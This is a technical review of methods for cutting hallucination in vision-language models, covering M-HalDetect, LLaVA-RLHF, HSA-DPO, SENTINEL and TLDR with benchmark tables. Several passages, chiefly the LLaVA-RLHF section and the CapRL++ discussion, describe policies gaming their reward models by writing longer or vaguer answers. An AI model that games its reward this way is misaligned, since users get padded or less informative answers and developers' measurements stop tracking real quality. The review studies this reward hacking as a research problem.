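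Those detectors were prompted without special training for the task, and all the leading models among them now have successors. But the pattern is a problem for using a detector as a reward model, because as captioners improve, their remaining errors become subtler and harder for detectors to spot. Saito and colleagues also found that detectors tend to accept sentences from the beginning of a description whether or not they are correct, and to favour captions written by their own underlying model. This favouritism cannot explain the case of LLaVA, since the detector there was a copy of InstructBLIP.

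### Where the score and the human ratings part

Gunjal and colleagues reported a strong correlation between the detector's scores and the human ratings. Across the twelve runs in their results, the correlation is −0.91 (negative because a lower detector score is better). The detector was an adequate substitute for a person in telling a bad set of answers from a good one, and they proposed it as an inexpensive way to choose training settings early on.

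Most of that correlation comes from the bad runs, however. Among the five with the best detector scores it drops to −0.43:

| Run | Detector's score (lower is better) | Truthful share, human rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, best of 16 | 0.159 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP, best of 64 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP, best of 16 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA, single answer | 0.383 | 0.805 |
| InstructBLIP after FDPO, temperature 0 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

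A correlation over five points is unreliable, and it nearly always shrinks within a narrow range. But that narrow range is the one that matters for a reward model, because optimisation pushes the policy towards it.

The detector and the human raters ranked the first two rows in opposite orders. The detector gave a typical sentence in LLaVA's selected answers an 85% chance of being free of hallucination, against 77% for InstructBLIP's. Human raters put InstructBLIP ahead, 0.87 to 0.834. With 50 images, the two models could be tied, but the human ratings don't support the large lead that the detector gave LLaVA.

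The run with FDPO has the worst detector score of the five but a middling human rating. People found its answers about as truthful as InstructBLIP's best of 16 (0.83 and 0.82), while the detector scored them noticeably worse (0.48 against 0.36). One possible explanation is that the detector selected the best-of-16 answers. It will have chosen some because they were true and others because it happened to err in their favour, so their scores probably look better than they deserve. The FDPO answers were not selected this way. But neither were LLaVA's single answers, and their score of 0.383 also looks too good for a truthful share of 0.805. The detector may just give better scores to answers in LLaVA's style.

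Answers could also become less specific without either column showing it. Gunjal and colleagues found descriptions slightly more generic after optimisation, and possibly less precise. They took this as a hint of overfitting to the training objective but did not measure it. "A drink on a table" is less likely to be wrong than "a blue cup on a table", and both the detector and the human raters would count it as fully truthful. The raters were independent of the detector, but they followed the instructions used to produce its training labels, which meant judging whether each statement was true and not what the description left out. Gunjal and colleagues recommended further reward models for how descriptive and informative an answer is.

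Gunjal and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n selection to approximate what reinforcement learning might achieve, and named reinforcement learning as the next step, with InstructBLIP as a candidate for the policy. *ViGoR* (2024) later fine-tuned LLaVA with a reward model built on fine-grained human feedback, combined with automatic checks by an object detector. Because best-of-n selection left InstructBLIP unchanged, it missed an important part of reinforcement learning, which would gradually have moved the model's answers away from the text that the annotators had labelled. Developers usually deal with this by labelling the new model's answers and training again, but Gunjal and colleagues did only one round of labelling and training.

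## LLaVA-RLHF: reinforcement learning that rewarded longer answers

In September 2023, a month after M-HalDetect appeared, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a vision-language model they named LLaVA-RLHF. Gunjal and colleagues had left this step for later. The feedback consisted of human judgements of which answer contained more hallucination. With ordinary RLHF, ratings of general answer quality rose but hallucination did not fall, apparently because longer answers earned a higher reward. Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model more information and penalised length. This raised the score on their own hallucination benchmark, but the model did badly when other researchers tested its image captions.

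### Ten thousand comparisons

Sun and colleagues first built a better starting policy by fine-tuning LLaVA on 98,000 of its original dialogues and about 122,000 yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions from human-annotated datasets. They called the result LLaVA-SFT+ (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) and made versions with 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) parameters.

LLaVA-SFT+ generated new versions of the last answer in 10,000 dialogues held back from this training. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared these versions in pairs. This cost about $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison.

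The instructions put honesty before helpfulness. In one worked example, the preferred answer about a busy street wrongly mentions an umbrella, while the other wrongly mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles. In another, both answers about skiing are accurate, so the one that says more about the risks is preferred. The paper also includes an example in which the label favours the answer that the explanation criticises. If the workers saw it in that form, it may have confused some of them.

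The reward model was a copy of LLaVA-SFT+ with a new layer that turned the last token's vector into a single score for both honesty and helpfulness. Sun and colleagues considered a separate reward model for honesty but left it for future work.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the false phrases in each answer instead of ranking whole answers. Training on 200 corrected answers gave about the same hallucination rate as training on 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons.

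### Training with PPO

Sun and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 22,000 questions with known answers and the other 50,000 held-back dialogues. They kept only the first question of each dialogue, because any hallucinations in earlier answers would carry over into the new ones.

Their algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). GRPO compares an answer with others for the same prompt, whereas PPO trains a value model to estimate, from an unfinished answer, what the final reward will be. With the settings Sun and colleagues chose, the advantage of the token at position $t$, before normalisation across the batch, is

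$$\hat{A}_t = r_\phi(I,x,y) - \beta\sum_{s=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid I,x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid I,x,y_{<s})} - V(I,x,y_{<t})$$

where $V$ is the value model's estimate and the sum is the KL penalty, counted token by token with $\beta = 0.1$. A token becomes more probable if the answer ends up with a better result than the value model predicted. Training ran for about 500 steps of 512 answers each.

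This KL penalty does little to prevent longer answers. Suppose the starting policy would end its answer at some point with probability 70%, and the trained policy always continues. This change adds $0.1 \times \log(1/0.3)$, or about 0.12 points, to the penalty. The extra sentences add almost nothing more if the starting policy could easily have written them after continuing. A slightly higher reward for longer answers is then enough to outweigh the penalty.

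### Higher ratings, same hallucination score

The reward model was weak because it started from LLaVA-SFT+, the same model whose perception was at fault. If LLaVA-SFT+ cannot tell whether the cup in the living room is blue or red, its copy will struggle to learn that "a red cup" is an error. In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model missed hallucinations in the policy's answers. A reward model that misses many errors often cannot distinguish two answers by honesty. It can still learn which one seems more helpful, and longer answers often do.

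Sun and colleagues ran an ablation, varying one part of the method at a time, and the results fit this account. All rows below use the 7B policy. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality; GPT-4 rates the answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
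| LLaVA-SFT+, no reinforcement learning | none | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| RLHF with the remedy | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Replacing the 7B reward model with a 13B one raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 5.6 points but did not improve the MMHal-Bench score, and the MMBench score fell further. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy earning higher rewards by writing longer answers instead of more truthful ones. The ablation doesn't include answer lengths, so we cannot check how much longer the answers became.

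LLaVA-Bench may have the same weakness as the reward model. Sun and colleagues point out that automated judges built on language models may favour verbose answers, so a seven-point gain could partly reflect length. The problem has persisted beyond these models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

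### Captions, known answers and a length penalty

Sun and colleagues named their remedy Factually Augmented RLHF. It mainly consists of giving the reward model text about the image. COCO photographs come with five existing captions, and questions from the A-OKVQA dataset come with three rationales, or written explanations of the right answer. The reward model receives this text both when it trains on the 10,000 comparisons and when it scores new answers, but the policy never receives it.

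In the living room example, the captions might mention a cat, a couch and a laptop, but no spoon. The reward model can compare the policy's answer with these captions, which is easier than looking for a spoon in the image. The captions help less with the cup's colour or position, which a short caption may well leave out.

The remedy also adds fixed terms to the reward. With $f$ for the factual text and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer, the total is

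$$R = r_\phi(I, f, x, y) + 2\,c(y) + \lambda_x\,\frac{|y|}{896}$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer to a question with a known answer and 0 otherwise, and 896 is the maximum length. An incomplete answer loses another 8 points. The coefficient $\lambda_x$ depends on the prompt: −10 for general questions, −40 for requests for a detailed description, and +2.5 for complex reasoning. If the signs are as printed, longer answers to reasoning questions earned a small bonus. These are also the questions on which LLaVA-Bench improved most, from 95.0 to 109.5 for the 7B model, compared with a rise from 74.6 to 79.0 for detailed descriptions.

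The penalty is large for descriptions. An extra 100 tokens lowers the score by 4.5 points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a 4.5-point lead corresponds to a 99% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

The full remedy raised MMHal-Bench from 1.8 to 2.1 and recovered most of the loss on MMBench. No run in the ablation used the captions without the other terms, so the captions' share of the improvement is unknown.

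The remedy also needs annotated images, because the reward model takes captions or rationales as input with every image it scores, and the correctness term needs a known answer. Developers who want to train on new kinds of images, such as screenshots, must first have them annotated. They also could not use this reward model as designed for best-of-n selection on a user's own photograph, which comes without captions. In a later version of the idea, *VCap* (2026) gives its reward model a reference caption as auxiliary information and treats the image as the ground truth. The reward model returns separate scores for correctness, completeness and text quality, whereas LLaVA-RLHF merged qualities into one score.

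Length penalties can have side effects too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model using GRPO with a penalty on each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some text reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for verbose answers, favoured concise wrong answers over correct ones.

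Captioning has the same difficulty. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, report that vision-language judges can favour verbose or overly brief captions, and that policies exploit either preference. *CapRL++* instead rewards a caption by how well a text-only model can answer multiple-choice questions from it. A policy could still raise that reward by putting as much as possible into the caption, so *CapRL++* adds a length term that gives full marks up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072.

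### Did the remedy reduce hallucination?

Sun and colleagues concluded that it did, but the detailed MMHal-Bench results in their appendix don't support this:

| Model | Average rating (0 to 6) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 1.76 | 67% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 2.05 | 68% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 2.43 | 55% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 2.53 | 57% |

The ratings rose while the share of answers with a hallucination stayed about the same. This is possible because the scale also measures how informative an answer is. Answers with a hallucination get 0, 1 or 2, and answers without one get 3 to 6. An answer that still contains a hallucination therefore gains two points if it goes from "not informative" to "very informative".

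Even the higher ratings could be due to chance, since there are only 96 questions. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so a difference of 0.3 between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

The question about the motorcycle with no rider shows how an answer can become both better and longer. LLaVA-SFT+ answered that the rider was a man. LLaVA-RLHF correctly described a parked motorcycle and did not guess the rider's gender. But it then discussed what the rider's gender might be and why assumptions can be harmful, without stating that there was no rider.

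The data-filtering experiment used this augmented reward model and left the hallucination scores largely unchanged. If the reward model had ranked LLaVA's dialogues by truthfulness, removing the lowest-ranked ones should have removed many false examples. So it may have been bad at detecting hallucinations even with captions, though the lack of negative feedback could also explain the result.

### Longer captions with more false objects

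Sun and colleagues did not report CHAIR. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, ran the original LLaVA-RLHF code on captioning benchmarks while testing a method that applies a reward model during generation. They compared it with LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA that had no RLHF:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-RLHF 7B |
|---|---|---|
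| COCO: captions with a false object (CHAIR-s) | 48.9% | 57.2% |
| COCO: false share of objects mentioned (CHAIR-i) | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| COCO: recall | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| COCO: average caption length | 90 words | 120 words |
| AMBER: answers with a false object | 31.8% | 48.7% |
| AMBER: recall | 49.3% | 53.0% |

On COCO, LLaVA-RLHF's captions were a third longer than LLaVA-1.5's but mentioned no larger share of the objects in the image. Length alone could account for the higher CHAIR-s. If LLaVA-1.5 kept making errors at the same rate per word, extending its captions to 120 words would raise its CHAIR-s from 48.9% to about 59%, slightly above LLaVA-RLHF's. The same calculation for AMBER, assuming the same difference in length, gives 40%. The actual figure was 48.7%, so LLaVA-RLHF's AMBER captions were probably less reliable as well as longer. They also mentioned a few more of the objects that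 were present.

Later sentences also tend to contain more false objects. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, confirmed this but argued that length itself is not the cause. When they cropped the image, or put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details, false objects appeared earlier. In their account, the model runs out of things it can recognise and then adds whatever suits the context. A reward for length would make a policy write past that point more often.

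Newer models show a similar pattern. *HalluCXR*, a 2026 benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, reports that Gemini 3 Flash's hallucinated answers averaged 1,406 characters, while its clean ones averaged 287. Some of that gap may exist because open-ended questions invite both longer answers and more errors.

### Answering questions and describing images

Mañas and colleagues were surprised by the result and suggested that performance on visual questions may predict performance on captions less well than researchers had assumed. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) had already found that when one of the two kinds of hallucination decreases, the other often increases. In one of their examples, a model shown a fruit stand with bananas correctly answers that there are no apples or oranges when asked directly, but writes that apples and oranges are on display when asked to describe the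 image.

A yes-or-no question gives the model one named object to check. When describing an image, the model has to choose what to mention and when to stop, and each additional object it mentions is another chance to be wrong. A model can therefore become more cautious in answering yes-or-no questions while its descriptions get worse.

The training of LLaVA-RLHF could have encouraged this. The correctness term gave the policy reliable feedback on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but did not cover descriptions, whose reward depended on the learned score. On POPE, where half of the correct answers are "yes", the 7B model's share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1% before reinforcement learning to 41.8% after it. The model became more cautious about confirming that an object was present, but its captions still included false objects.

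But LLaVA-RLHF also does worse than LLaVA-1.5 at answering questions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) retested the 7B models and found hallucinations in 71% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers on MMHal-Bench, against 61% for LLaVA-1.5. On the hardest POPE questions, LLaVA-RLHF's accuracy was 80.0%, against 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5. When Yu and colleagues tested the 13B version on MMHal-Bench, human evaluators found hallucinations in 65.6% of its answers and 52.1% of LLaVA-1.5's. Yu and colleagues used human evaluators because they found GPT-4 unreliable on this benchmark, although Sun and colleagues had reported 94% agreement between GPT-4 and people.

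These comparisons cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the models differ in other ways. LLaVA-1.5 7B takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and was trained on 665,000 instruction examples, while LLaVA-RLHF 7B takes images of 256 by 256 pixels and its starting model, LLaVA-SFT+, was trained on about 220,000. The 13B versions both use the higher resolution, and their results are more mixed. In the retest by Yang, Luo and colleagues, LLaVA-RLHF 13B was still worse than LLaVA-1.5 13B on AMBER, with false objects in 38.6% of answers against 31.8%, but better on Object HalBench, with 44.7% against 51.0%. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing captions from LLaVA-SFT+, and none of these three comparisons includes them.

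## HSA-DPO and SENTINEL: using detectors to build training pairs

In LLaVA-RLHF, the reward model scored every new answer the policy wrote, so its blind spots affected all of training. Two later methods, HSA-DPO and SENTINEL, use detectors only before training, to help decide which of two texts is better. The policy then learns from these pairs with DPO. In HSA-DPO, a specially trained detector flags false sentences and another model rewrites them. In SENTINEL, existing object detectors check several sentences written by the policy. Both methods cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mention a false object from about half to about one in twenty. HSA-DPO's policy also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the image. SENTINEL's published results don't include this measure, called recall.

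### Sentence labels from GPT-4

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, wanted detailed labels like those of M-HalDetect without paying people to write them. They generated descriptions of images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around objects and described them. GPT-4 labelled these descriptions using the boxes and their captions, without seeing the images. They also generated answers to harder questions from another collection, and GPT-4V, which can read images, labelled those.

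For each false sentence, the labelling model gave the type of error (object, attribute or relation), a reason and a severity. A slightly wrong colour scores 1, a noticeable error that leaves the scene understandable scores 2, and an invention that changes the scene scores 3.

The 2024 version of *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* reports 6,000 labelled descriptions and includes the instructions. The worked example in the instructions is questionable. It treats "standing on a tennis court" as a major error because the woman is in a stadium, but a stadium can contain a tennis court.

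### How accurate the detector was

The detector is a fine-tuned copy of InternVL-Chat-Plus, an open model with about 40 billion parameters. It writes its verdict on each sentence as text instead of using a classification layer, and either reports no hallucination or gives the type, reason and severity of the error.

Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on 150 text segments labelled by people. It correctly judged whether a segment was hallucinated 87.3% of the time, and got both that and the hallucination type right 74.3% of the time. On MHaluBench, a public test set, it judged 85.6% of claims correctly, compared with 81.9% for a system that combined GPT-4V with other visual tools.

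The percentages for the 150 segments can be turned back into approximate counts, which say more about the mistakes:

| | Trained detector | GPT-4V with two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated segments flagged, of 81 | 72 | 80 |
| Correct segments wrongly flagged, of 69 | 10 | 54 |
| Object errors given the right type, of 40 | 37 | 19 |
| Attribute errors given the right type, of 22 | 7 | 12 |
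| Relation errors given the right type, of 19 | 9 | 15 |

GPT-4V flagged nearly everything. It had also supplied some of the detector's training labels, but for those it was told to flag only what it was very confident about. The trained detector was far more selective, but it identified the correct type for fewer than half of the attribute and relation errors. It flagged most of the rest as the wrong type. This matters because another model then has to correct the error using the detector's explanation.

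### Detect, then rewrite

LLaVA-1.6-34B, prompted without further training, received the flawed answer and the detector's list of errors and wrote a corrected version. In the living room example, it might remove the spoon and make the red cup blue. The corrected text became the preferred answer and the original the dispreferred one. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 such pairs at $600, compared with $1,600 using GPT-4V and $4,800 using people.

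They trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 8,000 pairs, and also tried leaving out parts of the method:

| Training | Object HalBench: answers with a false object | AMBER: answers with a false object | AMBER: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Detect-then-rewrite, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
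| Detect-then-rewrite, severity weighting | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the detector. When the rewriting model worked without the detector's list of errors, training on its pairs improved the policy very little, presumably because the rewrites often left the errors in place.

Some of the published figures need correcting. The abstract gives reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER, but the results in the table amount to 89% and 63%. The AMBER baseline also looks too high. Two later tests of LLaVA-1.5-13B, including one by Yang and colleagues, found false objects in about 32% of answers. Against that baseline, the AMBER reduction is 58%, and rewriting without the detector produced no reduction.

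Object benchmarks may also overstate the improvement. GPT-4V rated the average severity of the errors at 0.80 before training and 0.60 after, a fall of only 25%. These ratings are unreliable, because GPT-4V flagged many correct segments, and they aren't independent of the training labels. But the improvement is plausibly smaller for errors that aren't about objects. Xiao and colleagues found limited gains on AMBER's questions about relations and actions, and suggested that their training pairs contained too few errors of that kind.

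### Weighting by severity

Ordinary DPO makes no distinction between a wrong colour and an invented person. HSA-DPO, short for hallucination severity-aware DPO, multiplies the dispreferred answer's term by $S$, the average severity of its sentences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)} - \beta\, S\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid I,x)}\right)\right]$$

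A correct sentence has severity 0, so a five-sentence answer whose only error is an invented person has $S = 3/5 = 0.6$, and one whose only error is a slightly wrong colour has $S = 0.2$. The first answer gets three times as much weight as the second, as intended. But ordinary DPO corresponds to $S = 1$, so both answers get less weight than they would in ordinary DPO, and adding correct sentences to an answer lowers its weight further. Unless $S$ is exactly 1, the prompt-only term in DPO's derivation no longer cancels, so the loss loses its exact link to the KL-penalised objective, as also happens in fine-grained DPO.

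Severity weighting lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only slightly, from 6.7% to 5.3%, or about four answers in 300. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B on the released pairs and found no benefit from the weighting on that benchmark. The rate fell from 53.0% to 37.7% with ordinary DPO and to 38.0% with severity weighting.

Their overall improvement was also much smaller than the original. They trained for one pass over the data instead of two, and the flawed answers probably came from the 13B model, so the 7B model was learning from another model's mistakes. Either difference could explain some of the gap, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

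### SENTINEL: pairs made from the policy's own sentences

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds its training pairs using two existing object detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO World, as checkers. It uses no rewriting model, human labels or detector trained for the purpose. Given a word such as "spoon", an object detector searches the image for regions that match it, without using the rest of the sentence.

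The procedure builds a description one sentence at a time:

1. The policy samples several candidates for the next sentence.
2. A parser extracts the objects that each candidate mentions.
3. Both object detectors look for each object. If both find it, it counts as real, and if neither does, it counts as hallucinated. If they disagree, it counts as uncertain and is ignored.
4. A candidate with only real objects becomes the preferred sentence, and one with a hallucinated object becomes the dispreferred sentence.
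5. The preferred sentence joins the description, and the policy samples candidates for the sentence after it.

Suppose the description so far is "A cat lies on a couch." One candidate for the next sentence adds a laptop on a table in front of the couch, and another adds a spoon on the table. If the detector flags only the spoon as a hallucination, the two candidates form a pair with the laptop sentence preferred, and the description continues from that sentence. Because the description includes only sentences that passed the check, the dispreferred sentence is always the first one with a detected hallucination.

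Training uses the DPO loss, with the description so far added to the prompt, so the model learns only which sentence to write next. When Peng and colleagues trained on the same number of whole-caption pairs instead, 10.1% of answers on Object HalBench mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 4.3% for single-sentence pairs.

LLaVA-1.5-7B reached the 4.3% rate, down from 52.7%, after training on 8,600 pairs from about 4,000 images. Its rate on AMBER fell from 35.5% to 14.6%. The method also worked on somewhat newer models. Peng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate on Object HalBench fell from 15.0% to 4.7% after training on pairs made from its own sentences.

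The parser discards colours and positions, so "a red cup stands to the right of a laptop" passes if both objects are in the image. A preferred sentence can therefore contain attribute and relation errors, the kinds current models make most often. The 7B model still improved on AMBER's yes-or-no questions about attributes (F1 rose from 64.0 to 67.6) and relations (67.7 to 70.6), but those questions don't measure how often such errors appear in its descriptions.

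### Does one error lead to more?

Peng and colleagues focused on the first error because they expected it to lead to others. Once the text mentions a spoon, the model is more likely to mention a bowl next, whether or not the image shows one.

To test this, they replaced a single sentence in the model's captions. The model normally chose its most probable words, but for the second sentence it sampled five candidates, and Grounding DINO helped select one without a hallucinated object. The model then continued as usual. Later sentences contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones than those in the original captions. Replacing the third sentence had a similar effect.

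The images were the same in both conditions, so difficult images can't explain the difference. But the replacement both removes a false object and changes the topic, and the new topic might itself lead to safer sentences. Replacing one true sentence with another would help separate the two effects.

Training results give the idea further support. Peng and colleagues varied which sentence joined the description during data collection:

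| Sentence added to the description | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, no hallucinated object | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| The model's most probable sentence | 8.6% | 15.6% |
| A hallucinated sentence | 14.3% | 18.6% |

Using training pairs that followed true text clearly helped. But training on pairs that followed a hallucinated sentence still cut the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 14.3%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on catching the first error.

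### Rewritten text or the policy's own

Peng and colleagues argue that rewritten answers are worse training data because their style differs from the policy's. If all the preferred texts come from one model and all the dispreferred texts from another, the policy can reduce the loss by learning the difference in style.

Yang and colleagues add a mathematical reason. Suppose the policy's own captions have a log-probability of about −50, and training raises a rewritten caption's log-probability from −130 to −90. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the dispreferred caption's log-probability doesn't change, the factor that scales each DPO update falls from 0.5 to 0.02. Learning from this pair has then nearly stopped, but the rewritten caption is still $e^{40}$ times less probable than one of the policy's own, so the policy will practically never write it.

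In their experiments, DPO barely changed the probability of 200 heavily revised answers. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on corrected and reference answers before applying DPO, 12.8% of its AMBER answers mentioned a false object, compared with 27.5% with DPO alone.

HSA-DPO reached 13.4% on the same benchmark without that step, which suggests that rewritten text can work. Its rewriting model belonged to the same family as the policy and received a list of specific errors to fix, so the corrections may have stayed close to the policy's wording.

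The direct test of style also showed only a small effect. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase both sentences in every SENTINEL pair without changing the content. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 4.3% to 4.8%, a difference of one or two answers in 300. The score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell from 32.6 to 31.3.

Using only the policy's own sentences also has a drawback. If every candidate repeats the same error, no true sentence is available to prefer, so no pair can be built. A rewriting model can supply a correction that the policy would never have written.

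### What a fixed dataset protects against

Suppose a detector wrongly accepts a phrase that appears in one answer in a thousand. With reinforcement learning, the phrase may eventually appear in most of the policy's answers. In a fixed dataset, it stays in about one pair in a thousand however long training lasts. The detector also doesn't score the policy's new answers during training, so the policy can't learn to use other phrases that the detector wrongly accepts.

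But the policy still learns from mistakes already in the pairs. In detect-then-rewrite, an error that the detector misses usually stays in both texts. DPO learns from the difference between them, so it gets little signal about that error. A false alarm does more harm. If the detector flags a cat that is in the image and the rewriting model removes it from the text, the policy learns to leave out the cat. The detector wrongly flagged 10 of the 69 correct segments in its test, so this can't have been rare.

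In SENTINEL, the object detectors' false positives and false negatives can both corrupt the training pairs. If both detectors detect a spoon that isn't there, the false sentence can become the preferred one, and if both miss a small but real fork, a true sentence can become the dispreferred one. If they regularly missed small objects, the policy would learn from thousands of pairs not to mention them, without having to find this weakness through its own search.

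Peng and colleagues compared different checkers and found that such mistakes strongly affect the trained policy. With OmDet, an object detector that often reported objects that weren't there, the policy had a false object in 19.3% of its Object HalBench answers. The rate was 14.3% with Grounding DINO alone, 12.3% with YOLO World alone, and 6.6% with both. In the main set-up, treating uncertain objects as real instead of ignoring them raised the rate from 4.3% to 10.3%.

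Because the pairs are fixed, Alqahtani and colleagues could check them before training. They had two small commercial models judge the 8,386 released HSA-DPO pairs, and rejected a pair only if neither model approved it. They rejected 7% of the pairs, or 15% when the prompt included two worked examples. No person checked these verdicts, so they are only estimates. They then repaired some of the rejected pairs, dropped the rest and added a different severity term to the loss. The results on Object HalBench were 36.0% and 40.3%, compared with 38.0% from the unfiltered pairs, so the changes made no clear difference.

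### What the trained models leave out

A policy trained on a fixed dataset can also learn to say less if the preferred texts tend to be shorter or more cautious. HSA-DPO training reduced average answer length from 579 to 467 (apparently in characters), and AMBER recall fell from 51.0% to 47.3%, a loss of about 7% of the real objects the policy used to mention. The share of mentioned objects that were false also fell, from 7.8% to 2.1%, so the policy did more than shorten its descriptions.

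SENTINEL is harder to assess because Peng and colleagues report three of AMBER's measures for descriptions but leave out recall. GPT-4o-mini's rating of how detailed the descriptions were rose slightly, from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10, but it was given only the description, so its rating can't show which objects are missing. In one of their examples, the original 13B model describes a beach umbrella with two chairs under it. The trained model writes four sentences about the umbrella and doesn't mention a chair, although GPT-4V's description of the same photograph includes one. The way preferred sentences were chosen may encourage this, since each had to mention an object already in the description.

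Results from other models make the missing figure more important. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) tested four vision-language models trained on preference pairs. All four had a lower CHAIR-i than the original model, but recall fell from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%. None of the four improved significantly on an F1 score that counts both false and missing objects.

General ability held up better with SENTINEL than with HSA-DPO. Peng and colleagues compared both on LLaVA-1.5-13B:

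| Test | Before training | HSA-DPO | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: answers with a false object | 46.0% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| VQAv2: questions about photographs | 80.0 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| TextVQA: reading text in images | 61.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| ScienceQA: science questions with images | 71.6 | 71.3 | 72.8 |
| MM-Vet: open questions, rated by GPT-4 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 36.2 |

HSA-DPO's losses are small, and the difference between the two methods on Object HalBench is about six answers in 300, which could be chance.

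The change on POPE was larger. On the benchmark's hardest questions, HSA-DPO's F1 score rose only from 84.5 to 84.9, and Xiao and colleagues reported only that score in the published paper. The 2024 version also gives precision and recall, which imply that the original model wrongly said "yes" to about 8% of the questions about absent objects, and the trained model to about 22%. After training, the model mentioned fewer false objects in its descriptions but agreed more often when a question named one, the reverse of what happened to LLaVA-RLHF. Alqahtani and colleagues found that the 7B model instead became slightly less likely to say "yes".

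## TLDR: a detector that scores every token

HSA-DPO and SENTINEL look for errors one sentence at a time. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced the Token-Level Detective Reward model, which scores each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. They objected to reward models that return one score for a whole answer, because a low score on a ten-sentence caption doesn't show a person or a model which word to fix. They also suspected, reasonably given LLaVA-RLHF, that such reward models weigh the text more than the image and give longer answers higher scores whatever errors they contain.

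Marking every token by hand is slow, so the detector was trained on errors that a language model had planted in correct text. It does well on planted errors, but there is much less evidence that it catches the errors models make on their own.

### Planting errors in correct text

The correct text came from two sources. Visual Genome has 1.7 million questions and answers about 108,077 images, and DOCCI has long, human-written captions for about 15,000 images. Because DOCCI is small, Fu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only model, merge the questions and answers about each Visual Genome image into a caption.

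The same model then made the text false. For a question, it wrote a wrong answer close to the right one. For a caption, it changed one or two details, following a separate prompt for each of eight error types. With a few details added to the living room, the types look like this:

| Error type | Correct text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | The cup is to the left of the laptop | The cup is to the right of the laptop |
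| Visual attribute | A blue cup | A red cup |
| Attribute binding | A blue cup and a grey laptop | A grey cup and a blue laptop |
| Object identification | A cat lies on a couch | A dog lies on a couch |
| Counting | One cup | Three cups |
| Small object | A tiny silver bell on the cat's collar | A tiny gold bell on the cat's collar |
| Text in the image | A sticker that reads "HOME" | A sticker that reads "WORK" |
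| Counterfactual | The laptop is open | The laptop is not open |

A further prompt checked that the new caption was not a paraphrase and that the change was of the intended type. The whole process produced about 1.2 million wrong answers and 650,000 altered captions. Spatial relations were the hardest to alter, and only about 54,000 captions have a spatial error, compared with about 100,000 for visual attributes.

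A token in the altered caption is labeled good if it also appears near the same place in the original, and bad if it doesn't. In "a red cup", only "red" is bad. Position matters because swapped attributes, such as "grey" and "blue" above, both appear in the original.

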